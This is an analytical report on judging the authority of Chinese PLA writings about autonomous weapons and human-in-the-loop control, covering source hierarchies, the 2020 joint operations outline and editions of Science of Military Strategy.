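# How to weigh Chinese military writings on autonomous weapons and human control

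## What are Chinese military writings on autonomy, and why does it matter who wrote them?

Chinese military writings on autonomy are textbooks, newspaper articles, journal papers and essays about weapons and command systems that can act with little or no human direction. They are written by officers and researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and by defense-industry engineers and academics at civilian universities. The PLA has said little officially about how it would use such systems, so foreign analysts who want to know whether a person would stay in control of them mostly read these texts. In *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) put the output at thousands of media commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles, most of them in Chinese. China also continues to accelerate its development of military AI and other technologies, according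 to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025).

### The Party's army and the people who write for it

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese state. In *Battlefield Singularity*, an early American study of the PLA and artificial intelligence, Kania (2017) pointed out that this could complicate the use of AI if Party leaders came to see AI as a challenge to their authority. The technology company Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they produced comments calling the Party corrupt and incompetent.

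The Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. The CMC would have to approve any binding rule on autonomous weapons. It also sets China's formal military strategy, the "military strategic guidelines", which it has not published in recent years. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of two of the CMC's generals. The commission normally has seven members, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted two left: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) that the Party raised the commission's one remaining general to the Politburo in late October.

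Two institutions beneath the CMC produce many of the texts that foreigners cite. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), founded in 1958, reports directly to the commission. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, described its work in *China's "New" Academy of Military Science*, a 2019 article in China Brief, which is published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization. Its fundamental job is to write what Western armed forces call doctrine, the internal guidelines for using military force, from small-unit tactics up to strategy. But AMS also publishes books and a journal, *China Military Science*, and drafts China's defense white papers, and its researchers write for newspapers. An essay by an AMS researcher is therefore not doctrine, even though it comes from the institution that writes doctrine.

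The National Defense University (NDU) trains commanders at the rank of senior colonel and above. Its publication best known abroad is a textbook called *Science of Military Strategy*, a title that AMS has also used for its own editions. In *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021), Wuthnow classed these volumes as teaching materials, not doctrine, though he thought it likely that the authors had seen the unpublished guidelines. Wuthnow works at an American school with the same name, which this report always calls the US National Defense University.

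### Autonomy and the "loop"

A weapon's autonomy is its capacity to carry out part of its task without a person directing that part. It comes in degrees and can differ from function to function. A missile may steer itself toward a target that an officer picked, or it may also pick the target. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in a December 2017 article on the neglect of drone crews that large remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Predator often need more people to operate than a typical crewed aircraft does.

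Military writers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle from sensing through decision to action. Chinese authors often borrow American colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Three positions recur in both Chinese and Western texts.

With a human in the loop (人在回路中), the system must wait for a person to approve each action. For example, software can hold a Predator-type armed drone on course, but a crew member at a ground station decides whether to fire.

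With a human on the loop (人在回路上), the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. For example, a warship's missile defenses in automatic mode can detect an incoming missile, calculate an intercept and fire while an operator watches. The operator has the authority to stop the engagement but may have only seconds to do so, which can make that authority hard to use.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is active. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area after launch, searches for radar signals and dives onto a radar it detects without anyone approving that particular target.

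### What people mean by human control

"Human control" is a less precise term than any of the loop positions. Some people take it to mean that a human must approve every strike. Others think it is enough that a commander chose the mission, the area and the kind of target beforehand, or that an identifiable person answers for the result. Diplomats and campaigners often speak of "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. This ambiguity also matters in arms control, because China has supported only limited measures on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and what any such measure covers depends on what counts as control.

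Chinese authors fall across this range. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 Chinese articles for CNA, an American research organization. Most of the writers expected people to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Two would have people choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, after which AI-enabled weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. Another wanted commanders at every level to make decisions and issue combat orders personally, and warned that total machine autonomy would be a disaster for humanity. All of these authors favor human control in some sense, but they would build very different weapons.

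The disagreement reflects a trade-off between judgment and speed. The standard example of the value of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 recognized that an early-warning system's report of an American attack was false. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, observed that an officer who trusted the system might have set off a nuclear war. The argument for speed is that an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. According to Kania (2017), some PLA thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. Commanders would then keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision.

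A Chinese writer who says that the commander keeps final authority rules out a war run wholly by machines, but not necessarily a weapon that selects and attacks targets under loose supervision.

### Intelligentization

Most Chinese discussion of these matters falls under the heading of *zhinenghua* (智能化), which English-language analysts usually translate as "intelligentization". The PLA uses the term for building AI into its forces and operations, and for the latest of the three stages into which it divides its own modernization.

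Mechanization (机械化) meant replacing human strength with machines, and it emphasized how far and fast a tank, ship or aircraft could move and how much its ammunition could destroy. Informatization (信息化), which Pollpeter and Kerrigan date from the 1990s, shifted attention to the networks that connect those platforms, and to collecting information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligentization adds AI and autonomy. The important difference for human control is that information systems assist people, whereas intelligentized systems take over some functions that people used to perform.

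The stages overlap. In his report to the Party congress in October 2017, Xi called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization before it had finished mechanizing. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2024) described a goal China set in 2020 to advance mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together by 2027. The defense ministry also said in 2020 that the PLA had "basically achieved" mechanization and made significant progress on informatization.

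The term "intelligentization" is broad, and Bresnick thinks its definitions are deliberately vague. Stokes includes quantum computing and big data in it, and Wuthnow adds robotics, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons. It covers logistics, training and maintenance as well as combat. An order to accelerate intelligentization is therefore authoritative evidence that the leadership wants more AI in the armed forces, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a person must approve a strike. Bresnick noted that, as of June 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on precisely how AI would fit into them.

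### Two findings that seem to conflict

Analysts working from published Chinese texts have reached rather different conclusions. Kania inferred in 2017 that the PLA might be less averse to taking humans out of the loop if doing so brought an advantage. Lim found in 2026 that articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI had increased in *PLA Daily*, the CMC's official newspaper, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

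Kania and Lim could both be right, even if the PLA didn't change its mind in between. Kania made a hedged forecast about behavior, at a time when she saw no formal PLA strategy for AI and expected officers to disagree among themselves. Lim measured what a newspaper prints. An army could affirm the commander's authority in its newspaper and still field a weapon that chooses its own targets. Its officers could also publish extravagant essays about machine warfare while serving under strict rules about who may fire.

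### Opinion, permission, doctrine and conduct

Much of the confusion goes away when readers ask separately what an author thinks, what the institution allows in print, what it has adopted as doctrine, and what its forces would do. Each question needs its own evidence, and an answer to one is at best a clue to the others.

A signed text most directly shows its author's opinion, though even that evidence calls for caution. Bresnick closely examined 59 Chinese journal papers that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12; most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. A civilian academic may know little about secret programs. A PLA researcher may know more but lack permission to discuss it, or may not know the latest work either. Authors also censor themselves, since open criticism of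 the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick therefore made no claim about how much influence his authors had. Such a paper establishes that someone with a certain job was willing to sign their name to a view.

Lim stresses that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without institutional authorization, so a claim that the newspaper carries year after year is one the PLA is content to be associated with. But editors can permit views that contradict each other. In a January 2019 *PLA Daily* article collected by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Li Minghai predicted that the strategic abilities of neural networks would take people "out of the loop". In June 2020 the same newspaper ran an article whose authors called human control of AI a requirement of the ethics of war. The editors allowed both views, but both cannot be PLA policy. Anyone who had read only one of the articles could have been confident and wrong about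 what the PLA had decided.

Doctrine is guidance that an armed force has formally adopted and expects its units to follow. A Chinese rule requiring human approval for certain strikes would be doctrine, as would a rule allowing commanders to skip that approval. Outsiders are unlikely to see either rule, because the PLA keeps much of its doctrine internal. In 2021, Pollpeter and Kerrigan judged from disagreements among the Chinese writers they studied that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare, and would probably need one before it could adopt doctrine on it. Their inference is reasonable, but writers could be arguing in newspapers even if a classified manual already contained a settled rule.

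The PLA treats theorizing as a step before doctrine. New regulations on "military theory work" took effect on March 1, 2026. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, describes a system in which units report problems, research teams take on projects, and evaluators test the results. The PLA must still incorporate any theory that passes into operational concepts and doctrine, and then train on it for months. Essays on the "winning mechanisms" of intelligentized war, a favorite topic, come near the start of this process, and many presumably go no further.

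Conduct is the hardest of the four to know, and usually the one people care about. It depends on how engineers built the weapon, how crews trained with it, what commanders do when they are losing, and how they habitually command. PLA leaders have tended to centralize decisions and distrust subordinates, sometimes skipping levels of command to direct a unit themselves. Kania thought this could make AI attractive as a way to avoid relying on unreliable people. One could as easily argue that commanders who don't trust their officers to make decisions won't trust machines either.

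Writings are weak evidence on such points, and the alternatives also have gaps. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA's current forces. Purchasing records help somewhat. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University center where Bresnick wrote his study, reviewed 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024. A contract notice can show that a PLA unit bought targeting software, but it will rarely show whether the operator has to press a button before the weapon fires, or whether he would switch that requirement off if missiles were approaching.

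## Which Chinese military texts carry authority, and which can outsiders read?

If the PLA has a rule on when an operator must approve a shot, it is probably in the operations regulations that the CMC issues to its forces, and foreigners cannot read those. They can read newspapers, essays and some textbooks, which commit the PLA to much less. A text's standing is how far it commits the institution behind it, rather than just its author. Analysts judge standing in several ways, though the best-known methods came from the study of diplomacy rather than weapons.

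### The ladder of standing

The table runs from the texts that bind the PLA most to those that bind it least.

| Text | What it is for | Who issues or approves it | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMC guidance and the military strategic guidelines | Setting strategy and the kind of war to prepare for | The CMC, following the Party leadership | Fragments in speeches, white papers and textbooks |
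| Operations regulations | Telling forces how to fight and train | The CMC at the top level | Titles and official summaries |
| Textbooks | Teaching officers | Editorial teams at AMS and the NDU | Several, mostly old |
| Reference works | Fixing the meaning of terms | AMS and other PLA bodies | Several, mostly from before 2015 |
| Academy journals | Debate among officers and theorists | The journal's editors | Less than before |
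| Newspapers | News, political messages and some military argument | Editors under the CMC's political department | *PLA Daily*, but no longer the navy and air force papers |
| Individual papers | The author's own argument | The author and the editors who accept it | Many, some by subscription |

*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a 2020 study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, describes a hierarchy of guidance that starts with the Party's military theory. This theory draws on Marx, Mao and later Party leaders, and the Party updates it whenever the leadership changes. The CMC then issues the strategic guidelines. In 1993 these told the PLA to prepare for local wars under high-tech conditions, and revisions in 2004 and 2015 put more weight on information. The guidelines are so broad that they could stay the same whether or not a drone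 needed permission to fire.

Outsiders look for evidence of the guidelines' content in less authoritative texts. In his 2021 China Brief article, Wuthnow noticed that a new NDU textbook described the PLA's "basic operational form" as "multi-domain integrated joint operations" instead of "integrated joint operations". That form is one of the key judgments in the guidelines, so he inferred that the CMC had probably revised them. This is a good use of a textbook, but it works only for phrases that analysts already know are part of the guidelines, and there is no such phrase for human control.

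Operations regulations (作战条令) come closest to what Western armed forces call doctrine. The PLA has issued them in generations, the first in the early 1960s and the fourth in 1999. According to Burke and colleagues, the PLA developed a fifth generation but never formally issued it. The Diplomat's *When Will the PLA Finally Update Its Doctrine?* (2017) described the slow revision as a "bottleneck" for joint operations and training. The CMC changed the strategy twice during those years, so for a long time the PLA's strategy was newer than its doctrine.

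Textbooks explain how to think about war, and officers study them at the academies. The main one for strategy is *Science of Military Strategy*, whose editions the next section compares. The main one for campaigns (large operations such as a blockade or an island landing) is *Science of Campaigns*, which the NDU published in 2006. Textbooks do not bind commanders as orders do. Reference works have a narrower use. For example, the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, edited by AMS, can settle what officers mean by a word but not whether their units do what it describes.

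Besides *China Military Science*, AMS publishes *Military Art*. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) judges the two journals to be arguably the most authoritative PLA periodicals, though both still publish debate. Newspapers are under political supervision. The PLA News Propagation Center, which answers to the CMC's Political Work Department, oversees *PLA Daily* and several sister publications, according to *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study of Chinese military intelligence-gathering published by the security company Recorded Future. Haver relied heavily on individual papers. She wrote that they need not represent official policy, but that they show how people inside the institutions probably see a subject.

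The new regulations on military theory work may make it harder to judge how much authority journal articles and papers carry. Tang reconstructed the regulations from official summaries, because the PLA has not released the full text. Party committees take overall responsibility for theory, and the panels that evaluate it include likely users as well as senior experts. But the PLA also wants to protect unorthodox "prototype" theories that have not yet won broad acceptance, and to accept uncommissioned research. An essay on autonomous swarms could therefore come from an approved project, a protected experiment or an officer's spare-time work, and foreign readers often won't be able to tell which.

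### The joint operations outline of 2020

On November 13, 2020, the state news agency Xinhua announced that the CMC had issued a trial outline on joint operations, in which several services fight under one command. Xi had approved the outline, which took effect on November 7. The PLA has never published the text. Finkelstein, who ran CNA's research on China, wrote the most detailed foreign account, *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (2021), which describes the outline as the PLA's first new joint doctrine in 20 years.

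The PLA has no single word for "doctrine" and instead uses the terms "operations regulations", "operational methods" (战法) and "operations laws" (作战法规). The new document is a *gangyao* (纲要), a high-level statement of essentials that its readers must learn and carry out. PLA writers use the same word for the main American operations manuals. The defense ministry translates *gangyao* as "guidelines", but "outline" avoids confusion with the military strategic guidelines.

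The outline is the top document in a new system of operations regulations. An officer from the CMC's Joint Staff Department said on state television that it has a "binding effect" on the regulations below it. Finkelstein expected the services and the regional theater commands to write more specific documents, as happened after 1999. If the PLA has a written rule on who may release a particular armed drone, that rule is more likely to be in a document of that kind than in the outline.

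Finkelstein worked from 37 articles that Chinese media published between November 2020 and March 2021. Most of them repeated the same official language, and he thought the PLA had kept the descriptions superficial on purpose. He judged that the outline covers at least command relationships, the principles of joint operations, training, the development of future weapons, civilian mobilization and political work, though he labeled much of this speculation. His list does not include human approval of attacks, but a summary could easily leave that out, so its absence is very weak evidence that the outline doesn't cover it. A major general at AMS wrote that the outline would help speed up the development of intelligent warfare, and one official reason for issuing it, which Morris quotes, was to speed up the development of unmanned and other advanced weapons.

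Joint Staff Department officers told PLA officers that the outline is law and every article is an order, but also that they must apply it flexibly, because no set of regulations can foresee every situation in battle. A commander who ignores the outline commits the political error of "liberalism", and one who follows it by rote commits "dogmatism". Finkelstein found much the same advice in British and American manuals, under which doctrine is authoritative but commanders must use judgment. An outsider who obtained the outline and found a requirement for human approval would therefore still need to know whether a commander could set that requirement aside in an emergency. The outline is also a trial version, which the CMC can revise after exercises without telling outsiders.

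### How analysts grade a text

The usual tests for books come from CNA. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, considered them the best guidelines available for PLA sources. The analyst first looks at who produced the book. A principal editor with an editorial committee suggests an institutional product, while one or two named authors suggest a personal one. The analyst then tries to find out whether the relevant PLA departments coordinated on the text, since coordination gives the departments that would have to carry out the ideas a chance to object.

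In another 2015 article, *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, Mattis compared *Science of Military Strategy* with *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book that is popular abroad. Thirty-five AMS researchers produced *Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it with PLA departments, while two colonels wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* as individuals thinking about the future of war. Mattis advised readers to distrust any analyst who prefers the colonels' book as a guide to settled PLA thinking.

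The CNA tests measure how much institutional backing a book has, not whether anyone has adopted its contents. A committee can speculate as freely as an individual officer. Mattis also warned that PLA publications often fail to distinguish the capabilities and doctrine the PLA has from those it wants, so even a well-coordinated chapter on autonomous weapons might describe what the PLA hopes to have in the 2030s.

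For official statements, the standard ranking is in Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, which the US National Defense University published. They wanted to know how an outsider could tell that Beijing was seriously threatening to use force. Their method goes roughly as follows:

1. Decide whether the statement comes from a leader, from a government body or from *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee.
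2. Find its rank within that group. The Party's general secretary outranks a Politburo member, who outranks a provincial chief. A government statement outranks a foreign ministry statement, which outranks a remark by the ministry's spokesman. In *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks a "commentator article", and ordinary signed articles do not count at all.
3. Compare the wording with a list of stock warnings. The mild ones say that the other side is "playing with fire", and the strongest say that China will certainly counterattack.
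4. See whether the rank and the wording both rise as the crisis goes on.

Godwin and Miller found this pattern before China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and in several disputes over Taiwan that stopped short of war. Miller, in *Valedictory*, traced the approach to earlier analysts of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

It works for threats because a threat is useless if the other side doesn't recognize it, so Beijing has a reason to keep its signals consistent. The PLA has no similar reason to help foreigners tell its doctrine from its officers' essays, and may prefer that the difference stay unclear to them.

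Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, sorts sources into three groups. Authoritative sources explicitly speak for the regime. Quasi-authoritative ones do so indirectly, usually under a pen name that sounds like the name of an office. "Zhong Sheng" in *People's Daily*, for example, sounds like "voice of the Central". Everything else is non-authoritative, including almost all signed articles and everything in *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreign journalists often quote.

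The groups differ greatly in size. In his 2012 study of China's reaction to the U.S. shift of attention to Asia, *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, Swaine found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative items and about a hundred non-authoritative ones. The authoritative remarks were restrained, and most of the sharp criticism was in the other two groups. A reader who mixed all three would have thought Beijing angrier than its official statements indicated.

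Swaine's system can miss authoritative statements that outsiders don't see for years, a weakness that matters for military texts. In *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, a 2021 essay for China Leadership Monitor, he reported finding no open source that clearly quoted Xi using the phrase "a rising East and a declining West". Czin and Matthias returned to the question in 2026 in *Occidental Fall*, using the same three groups. By then, the Party journal *Qiushi* had published, in January 2025, a 2023 speech in which Xi contrasted the rise of the East with the decline of the West. The delay shows that the absence of a public statement is weak evidence about what leaders say in private, though the speech cannot show what Xi thought in 2021.

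### Where the methods disagree

The methods differ on *PLA Daily*. Godwin and Miller place its editorials and commentator articles a step or more below those of *People's Daily*, and normally leave them out of their ranking of warnings. Swaine's China Leadership Monitor essay counts them as authoritative. Godwin and Miller's choice is reasonable for a threat of war, which the Party leadership would make. Swaine's seems better for a question about weapons and command, because the CMC's own newspaper is closer to the people who decide, though neither method treats an editorial as doctrine.

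Signed articles are also hard to classify. In November 2020 *PLA Daily* ran a piece by Cheng Ronggui, a member of the CMC's Training and Administration Department, on the joint operations outline. Swaine treats signed articles like this as non-authoritative unless a senior official wrote them. Finkelstein treated Cheng's description of the outline as authoritative, presumably because of where Cheng worked. I think Finkelstein was right in this case, because an officer whose department deals with a regulation can be a better guide to it than an unsigned editorial that praises it.

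Analysts also disagree about textbooks. Morris groups *Science of Military Strategy* with the PLA's doctrinal texts, while Wuthnow calls it teaching material. They disagree partly because "authoritative" can mean that a text represents the regime's position, that several departments cleared it, or that soldiers must obey it. Departments can approve a textbook without requiring anyone to follow it.

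### A checklist, and an invented article to try it on

Six questions cover most of what these methods have in common.

1. Who issued it? The CMC can bind the whole PLA, and a publisher can bind nobody.
2. What post does the author hold? A serving officer in the department that writes the rules is usually a better guide than a lecturer or a retired general. Mattis complained that English-language reports cite retired officers and academics more than senior commanders.
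3. Where did it appear? In a newspaper, it also matters whether the piece is an editorial, a commentator article, a pen-name article or an ordinary signed one.
4. Who is the intended reader? Some Chinese authors write to rally the public or deter an enemy. PLA editors also know that foreigners are reading. Haver cites a 2020 article in which a PLA media official warned that foreign intelligence agencies extract military secrets from public reports.
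5. Is the wording descriptive or prescriptive? Descriptive wording reports what units do or what a rule requires. Prescriptive wording says what ought to happen. In a regulation that is the rule itself, but in an essay it suggests that the PLA has not yet done what the author wants.
6. Does the claim recur elsewhere? Repetition by a body with its own authority counts for much more than copying. Dozens of articles described the 2020 outline, and most of them took their words from the same official source.

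In an invented example, a news site reports that China's military will let drone swarms choose their own targets. The site's source is an article in an AMS journal by two associate researchers at the academy, who write that swarms "should select and strike targets autonomously when communications fail".

No official body issued the article. The two researchers who wrote it work at the institution that drafts doctrine, so they may know what their colleagues are considering, but nothing suggests that they write the rules for drones. The journal exists for debate and is read mostly by other officers and theorists, so the article is less likely to have been written to influence foreigners. If the translation is accurate, the word "should" marks a proposal. The same sentence appears in three other places, but the same researchers wrote two of those articles and the third quotes them, so all four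 count as one source.

The news site could accurately have reported that two AMS researchers want swarms to choose targets when communications fail. If a committee-edited NDU textbook later made the same point, the site could add that the PLA teaches the idea to its officers. Only an order or regulation would justify the original claim about what the military will do, and even then the PLA might apply it flexibly in combat.

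### Why the most binding texts are the hardest to get

Outsiders cannot read the texts that would do best on this checklist, and Morris, a former RAND analyst now at the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, argues that the situation is getting worse. By his account, the 2006 *Science of Campaigns* is still the only authoritative textbook on how the PLA would conduct a campaign. It came out ten years before the PLA reorganized itself into joint theater commands, and it does not cover AI or autonomous systems. Morris adds that it predates the turn to "informationized" war. That is hard to reconcile with the 2004 guidelines that Burke and colleagues describe, but he is surely right that the book is too old to help with autonomy. The textbook on missile campaigns dates from 2004, when China's missile force still had a different name.

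Several years ago the PLA also cut off access to the periodicals *Air Force News* and *People's Navy*, which had carried detailed reporting on those services. It appears to have stopped offering *China Military Science* to the public too, though individual articles were still reaching foreign readers in the second half of 2026. China last published a defense white paper in July 2019.

On February 8, 2025, China's internet regulator released rules on military information online. The rules ban people from producing, copying or spreading military secrets, defense-industry secrets and other undisclosed information. The forbidden subjects include weapons tests, exercises, deployments, and the organization and capabilities of units. The rules apply to individual social media users as well as companies. Officials said they wanted to stop false reports and leaks. Morris thought it too early to measure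 the effects but saw signs that people had become more cautious about sharing.

Outsiders can still follow *PLA Daily*, ministry press conferences, technical journals and social media. The theater commands post about their exercises on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and hobbyists often spot new equipment before any official mentions it. These sources can show that a drone exists and sometimes that a unit has trained with it, but they seldom show who has to authorize its attacks.

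All this biases foreign research toward newspapers and essays. The bias is especially strong for autonomy because the subject is new. An analyst of amphibious landings can at least start from an old textbook, but almost all public writing about AI in combat is in articles and papers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied one collection of these, and Bresnick studied another.

The direction of the bias depends on what a person reads. Someone who reads mostly *PLA Daily* will find many assurances that the commander stays in charge, while someone who reads mostly futurist essays will find descriptions of machines that outpace human thought. Both can quote plenty of Chinese sources, but neither will have seen an official rule. Because officials are silent, readers also have nothing better to compare striking essays with, so the essays look more important than they are.

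Morris worries most about mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the other side would act as one's own side would. In American wargames, he has seen colleagues who played China attack civilians or launch nuclear weapons early in a conflict, which he considers contrary to China's record and its military texts. This is an odd example for his case, though, because Americans could already read the texts that those players contradicted. Better access would not have helped if nobody had read them. Morris describes the texts as "guideposts, not predictors", and accepts that classified intelligence fills some of the gaps for those who can see it.

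### The end of public translations

Many foreign readers have also lost a source of translations, this time because of the United States government. For decades its Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), part of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), monitored and translated foreign broadcasts, newspapers and speeches. Researchers could buy many of the reports, and large libraries kept them. The reports gave China specialists a quick way to read official media and military writings, some of which existed only on paper and were hard to obtain.

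After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the service turned toward intelligence work for government users. It became the Open Source Center in 2005, and many universities lost access to its current reporting. In 2013 the CIA closed World News Connection, the subscription service that had provided the translations to libraries and researchers. In 2016 the center became the Open Source Enterprise, part of a CIA directorate, and few people outside the government have been able to use it since.

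Every analyst outside government must now find, choose and translate texts independently, or rely on someone else who has. Two people who disagree about a Chinese article may be working from different English versions, and a reader who doesn't know Chinese cannot easily check either. Volunteers are more likely to translate a short, dramatic essay than a long chapter on command procedures.

Morris wants Congress to move the translation service from the CIA to the Library of Congress, as a "National Foreign Information Repository". The library already collects foreign material, manages large digital archives and has a reputation for political neutrality. Public universities, nonprofits and established think tanks could apply for access.

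Morris answers several objections. The CIA may not want to give up the service, so Congress would have to require it to by law, perhaps in an annual intelligence or defense bill. Commercial databases already sell some of the same material, but many users cannot afford them, and companies have little reason to collect obscure PLA journals. On copyright, he replies that the repository could offer excerpts, summaries and catalog data instead of whole publications, and could negotiate licenses for more. Machine translation is now cheap, but he argues that people still have to judge who an author is and whether a passage is guidance or speculation.

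That last answer is the most persuasive because it describes the grading that a raw translation leaves undone. Morris's plan for access is less convincing. He objects that journalists, independent researchers and foreign partners cannot afford commercial databases, yet his list of eligible users excludes most of them. He also has no real solution for funding, although cost was one reason the old service closed. And the repository could only translate what the PLA releases. It would make *PLA Daily* and the surviving journals much easier to use, but the 2020 outline would still be unavailable.

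## How much does the Science of Military Strategy settle about autonomy?

*Science of Military Strategy* is the PLA text that foreigners most often take for an official answer. Generals edit it, senior officers study it, and the 2020 edition has more about AI than the previous one. But it sets no rule on who must approve an attack. It treats intelligentization mainly as a trend in warfare and a requirement for future equipment. Even if it did set such a rule, a textbook could not bind PLA units.

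### Seven books with one title

Two institutions have each published their own series titled *Science of Military Strategy*. In China Brief, Wuthnow lists five editions and two revisions. The revisions, from 2017 and 2020, both update the NDU's 2015 edition.

Some of what outsiders know about the AMS books comes from *Chinese Military Strategy* (Kulacki 2017), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Kulacki had met several people who wrote the 2013 edition, including a general who had also worked on the previous two. The general said that AMS has no fixed schedule for new editions and described what had prompted each one.

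| Year | Publisher | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | AMS | Concern about relations with the Soviet Union |
| 1999 | NDU | The NDU's first edition |
| 2001 | AMS | New military technology, as seen in the 1991 Gulf War |
| 2013 | AMS | No single cause; the general called it "forward-looking" |
| 2015 | NDU | New edition, edited by a team under Xiao Tianliang |
| 2017 | NDU | Revision with 24 chapters and 442 pages |
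| 2020 | NDU | Revision with 25 chapters and 452 pages |

Other sources count differently. One common list credits four editions (1987, 2001, 2013 and 2020) to AMS, but one of these is an NDU revision, and the list omits the NDU's other volumes. Counting only AMS books gives three, and leaving out revisions gives five.

The count hardly matters, but wrongly crediting AMS makes a passage on AI look more like a rule, because AMS drafts the PLA's doctrine while the NDU trains its senior commanders. The mistake also makes it easy to read any difference between the 2013 and 2020 books as a change in the PLA's view, when two groups of professors may simply disagree. Wuthnow's comparison of the 2017 and 2020 books is much safer because the publisher, the lead editor and most of the structure stayed the same.

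A citation to "the" *Science of Military Strategy* is therefore incomplete without a year and a publisher.

### Who wrote the 2020 revision, and for whom

Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then the NDU's deputy commandant, led the drafting team (通稿组). Its members included Major General Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of the university's National Security College, and two professors from its Military Strategy Research Office, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team coordinated the chapters. Wuthnow found that the result reads like a single work rather than a collection of essays.

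The NDU edition is clearly an institutional product by the CNA tests, but it may have less backing than the 2013 edition, which a team under Major General Shou Xiaosong coordinated with the relevant PLA departments. Wuthnow describes coordination among the NDU's own authors and does not mention clearance by anyone else. The 2013 edition has the best evidence of wide clearance, but it came out four years before Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Analysts of autonomy who need an edition that covers intelligentization have to use the NDU one, despite its weaker evidence of clearance.

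Careful editing also makes the book less informative for outside readers, because a team that wanted a coherent text would probably have removed any disagreement among the specialists about how far to trust machines.

The NDU has used earlier editions in its courses, so the readers are mainly senior officers. Some of them will command drone operators or run the staffs that write the operators' procedures. The book contains no rules itself, but what these officers learn about AI could affect the PLA's rules later.

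### What the 2020 authors wrote about AI

The book has three parts. The first covers strategic theory, decisions and planning, mostly in abstract terms that do not refer to the PLA. The second covers deterrence, crises, war planning and military operations. The third describes how each of the services and other forces should develop. The book discusses AI in several places.

One reason the postscript (p. 452) gives for the revision is to adapt to a major trend, the shift in the form of warfare from informatization to intelligentization. It also mentions the recent reforms of the armed forces and a new version of the military strategic guidelines.

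Chapter 10, on war planning, has a new section on the features of "informationized local wars", the PLA's established term for the kind of war it prepares for. The Science of Military Strategy says (p. 185) that military intelligentization is developing rapidly and that these wars are showing intelligentized features more and more clearly. The wording is cautious, in that it describes AI as changing the character of informationized war but does not yet give the war a new name.

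Most of the service chapters now list intelligentization among the things a force needs to develop. In the navy chapter (chapter 18), the 2017 edition discussed mechanized and informationized systems. The 2020 edition rewrote the section on equipment and called for progress in research on a range of "intelligentized equipment" (p. 367). This wording is prescriptive in the terms of the checklist above, so it is good evidence that NDU strategists wanted the navy to develop such equipment, but it doesn't show whether the navy had any or how crews would use it.

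Chapter 23, on the Joint Logistic Support Force, is the only entirely new chapter, and it calls for "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities" (无人智能化保障能力). The chapter deals with supply, medical services, transport and military infrastructure, so the phrase could refer to driverless trucks. A count of the word "unmanned" in the book would include this passage, but it would be a mistake to use it as evidence about weapons.

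*The Science of Military Strategy* addresses the human role most directly in a new section of chapter 10 on wartime political work, the Party's effort to organize its troops and keep them loyal (pp. 212–216). The section calls for keeping troops united in their thinking, Party organizations strong and morale high. It says that psychological warfare and attempts to induce defections have intensified under informationized and intelligentized conditions, and it calls for political officers to make more use of social media such as WeChat and Weibo.

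All of this concerns the Party's control over people, which is different from people's control over machines. Two armies could both have completely loyal officers while one required an officer to approve each strike and the other let its drones strike without approval. Party control could even favor automation, if leaders trusted software more than they trusted the captain of a distant ship. The section shows that the NDU did not expect AI to make soldiers' loyalty unimportant, but it doesn't show what those soldiers would be allowed to delegate to machines.

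The title of chapter 12, "War Control" (战局控制), could also mislead someone reading a table of contents in English. It refers to steering the course of a war, not to supervising weapons.

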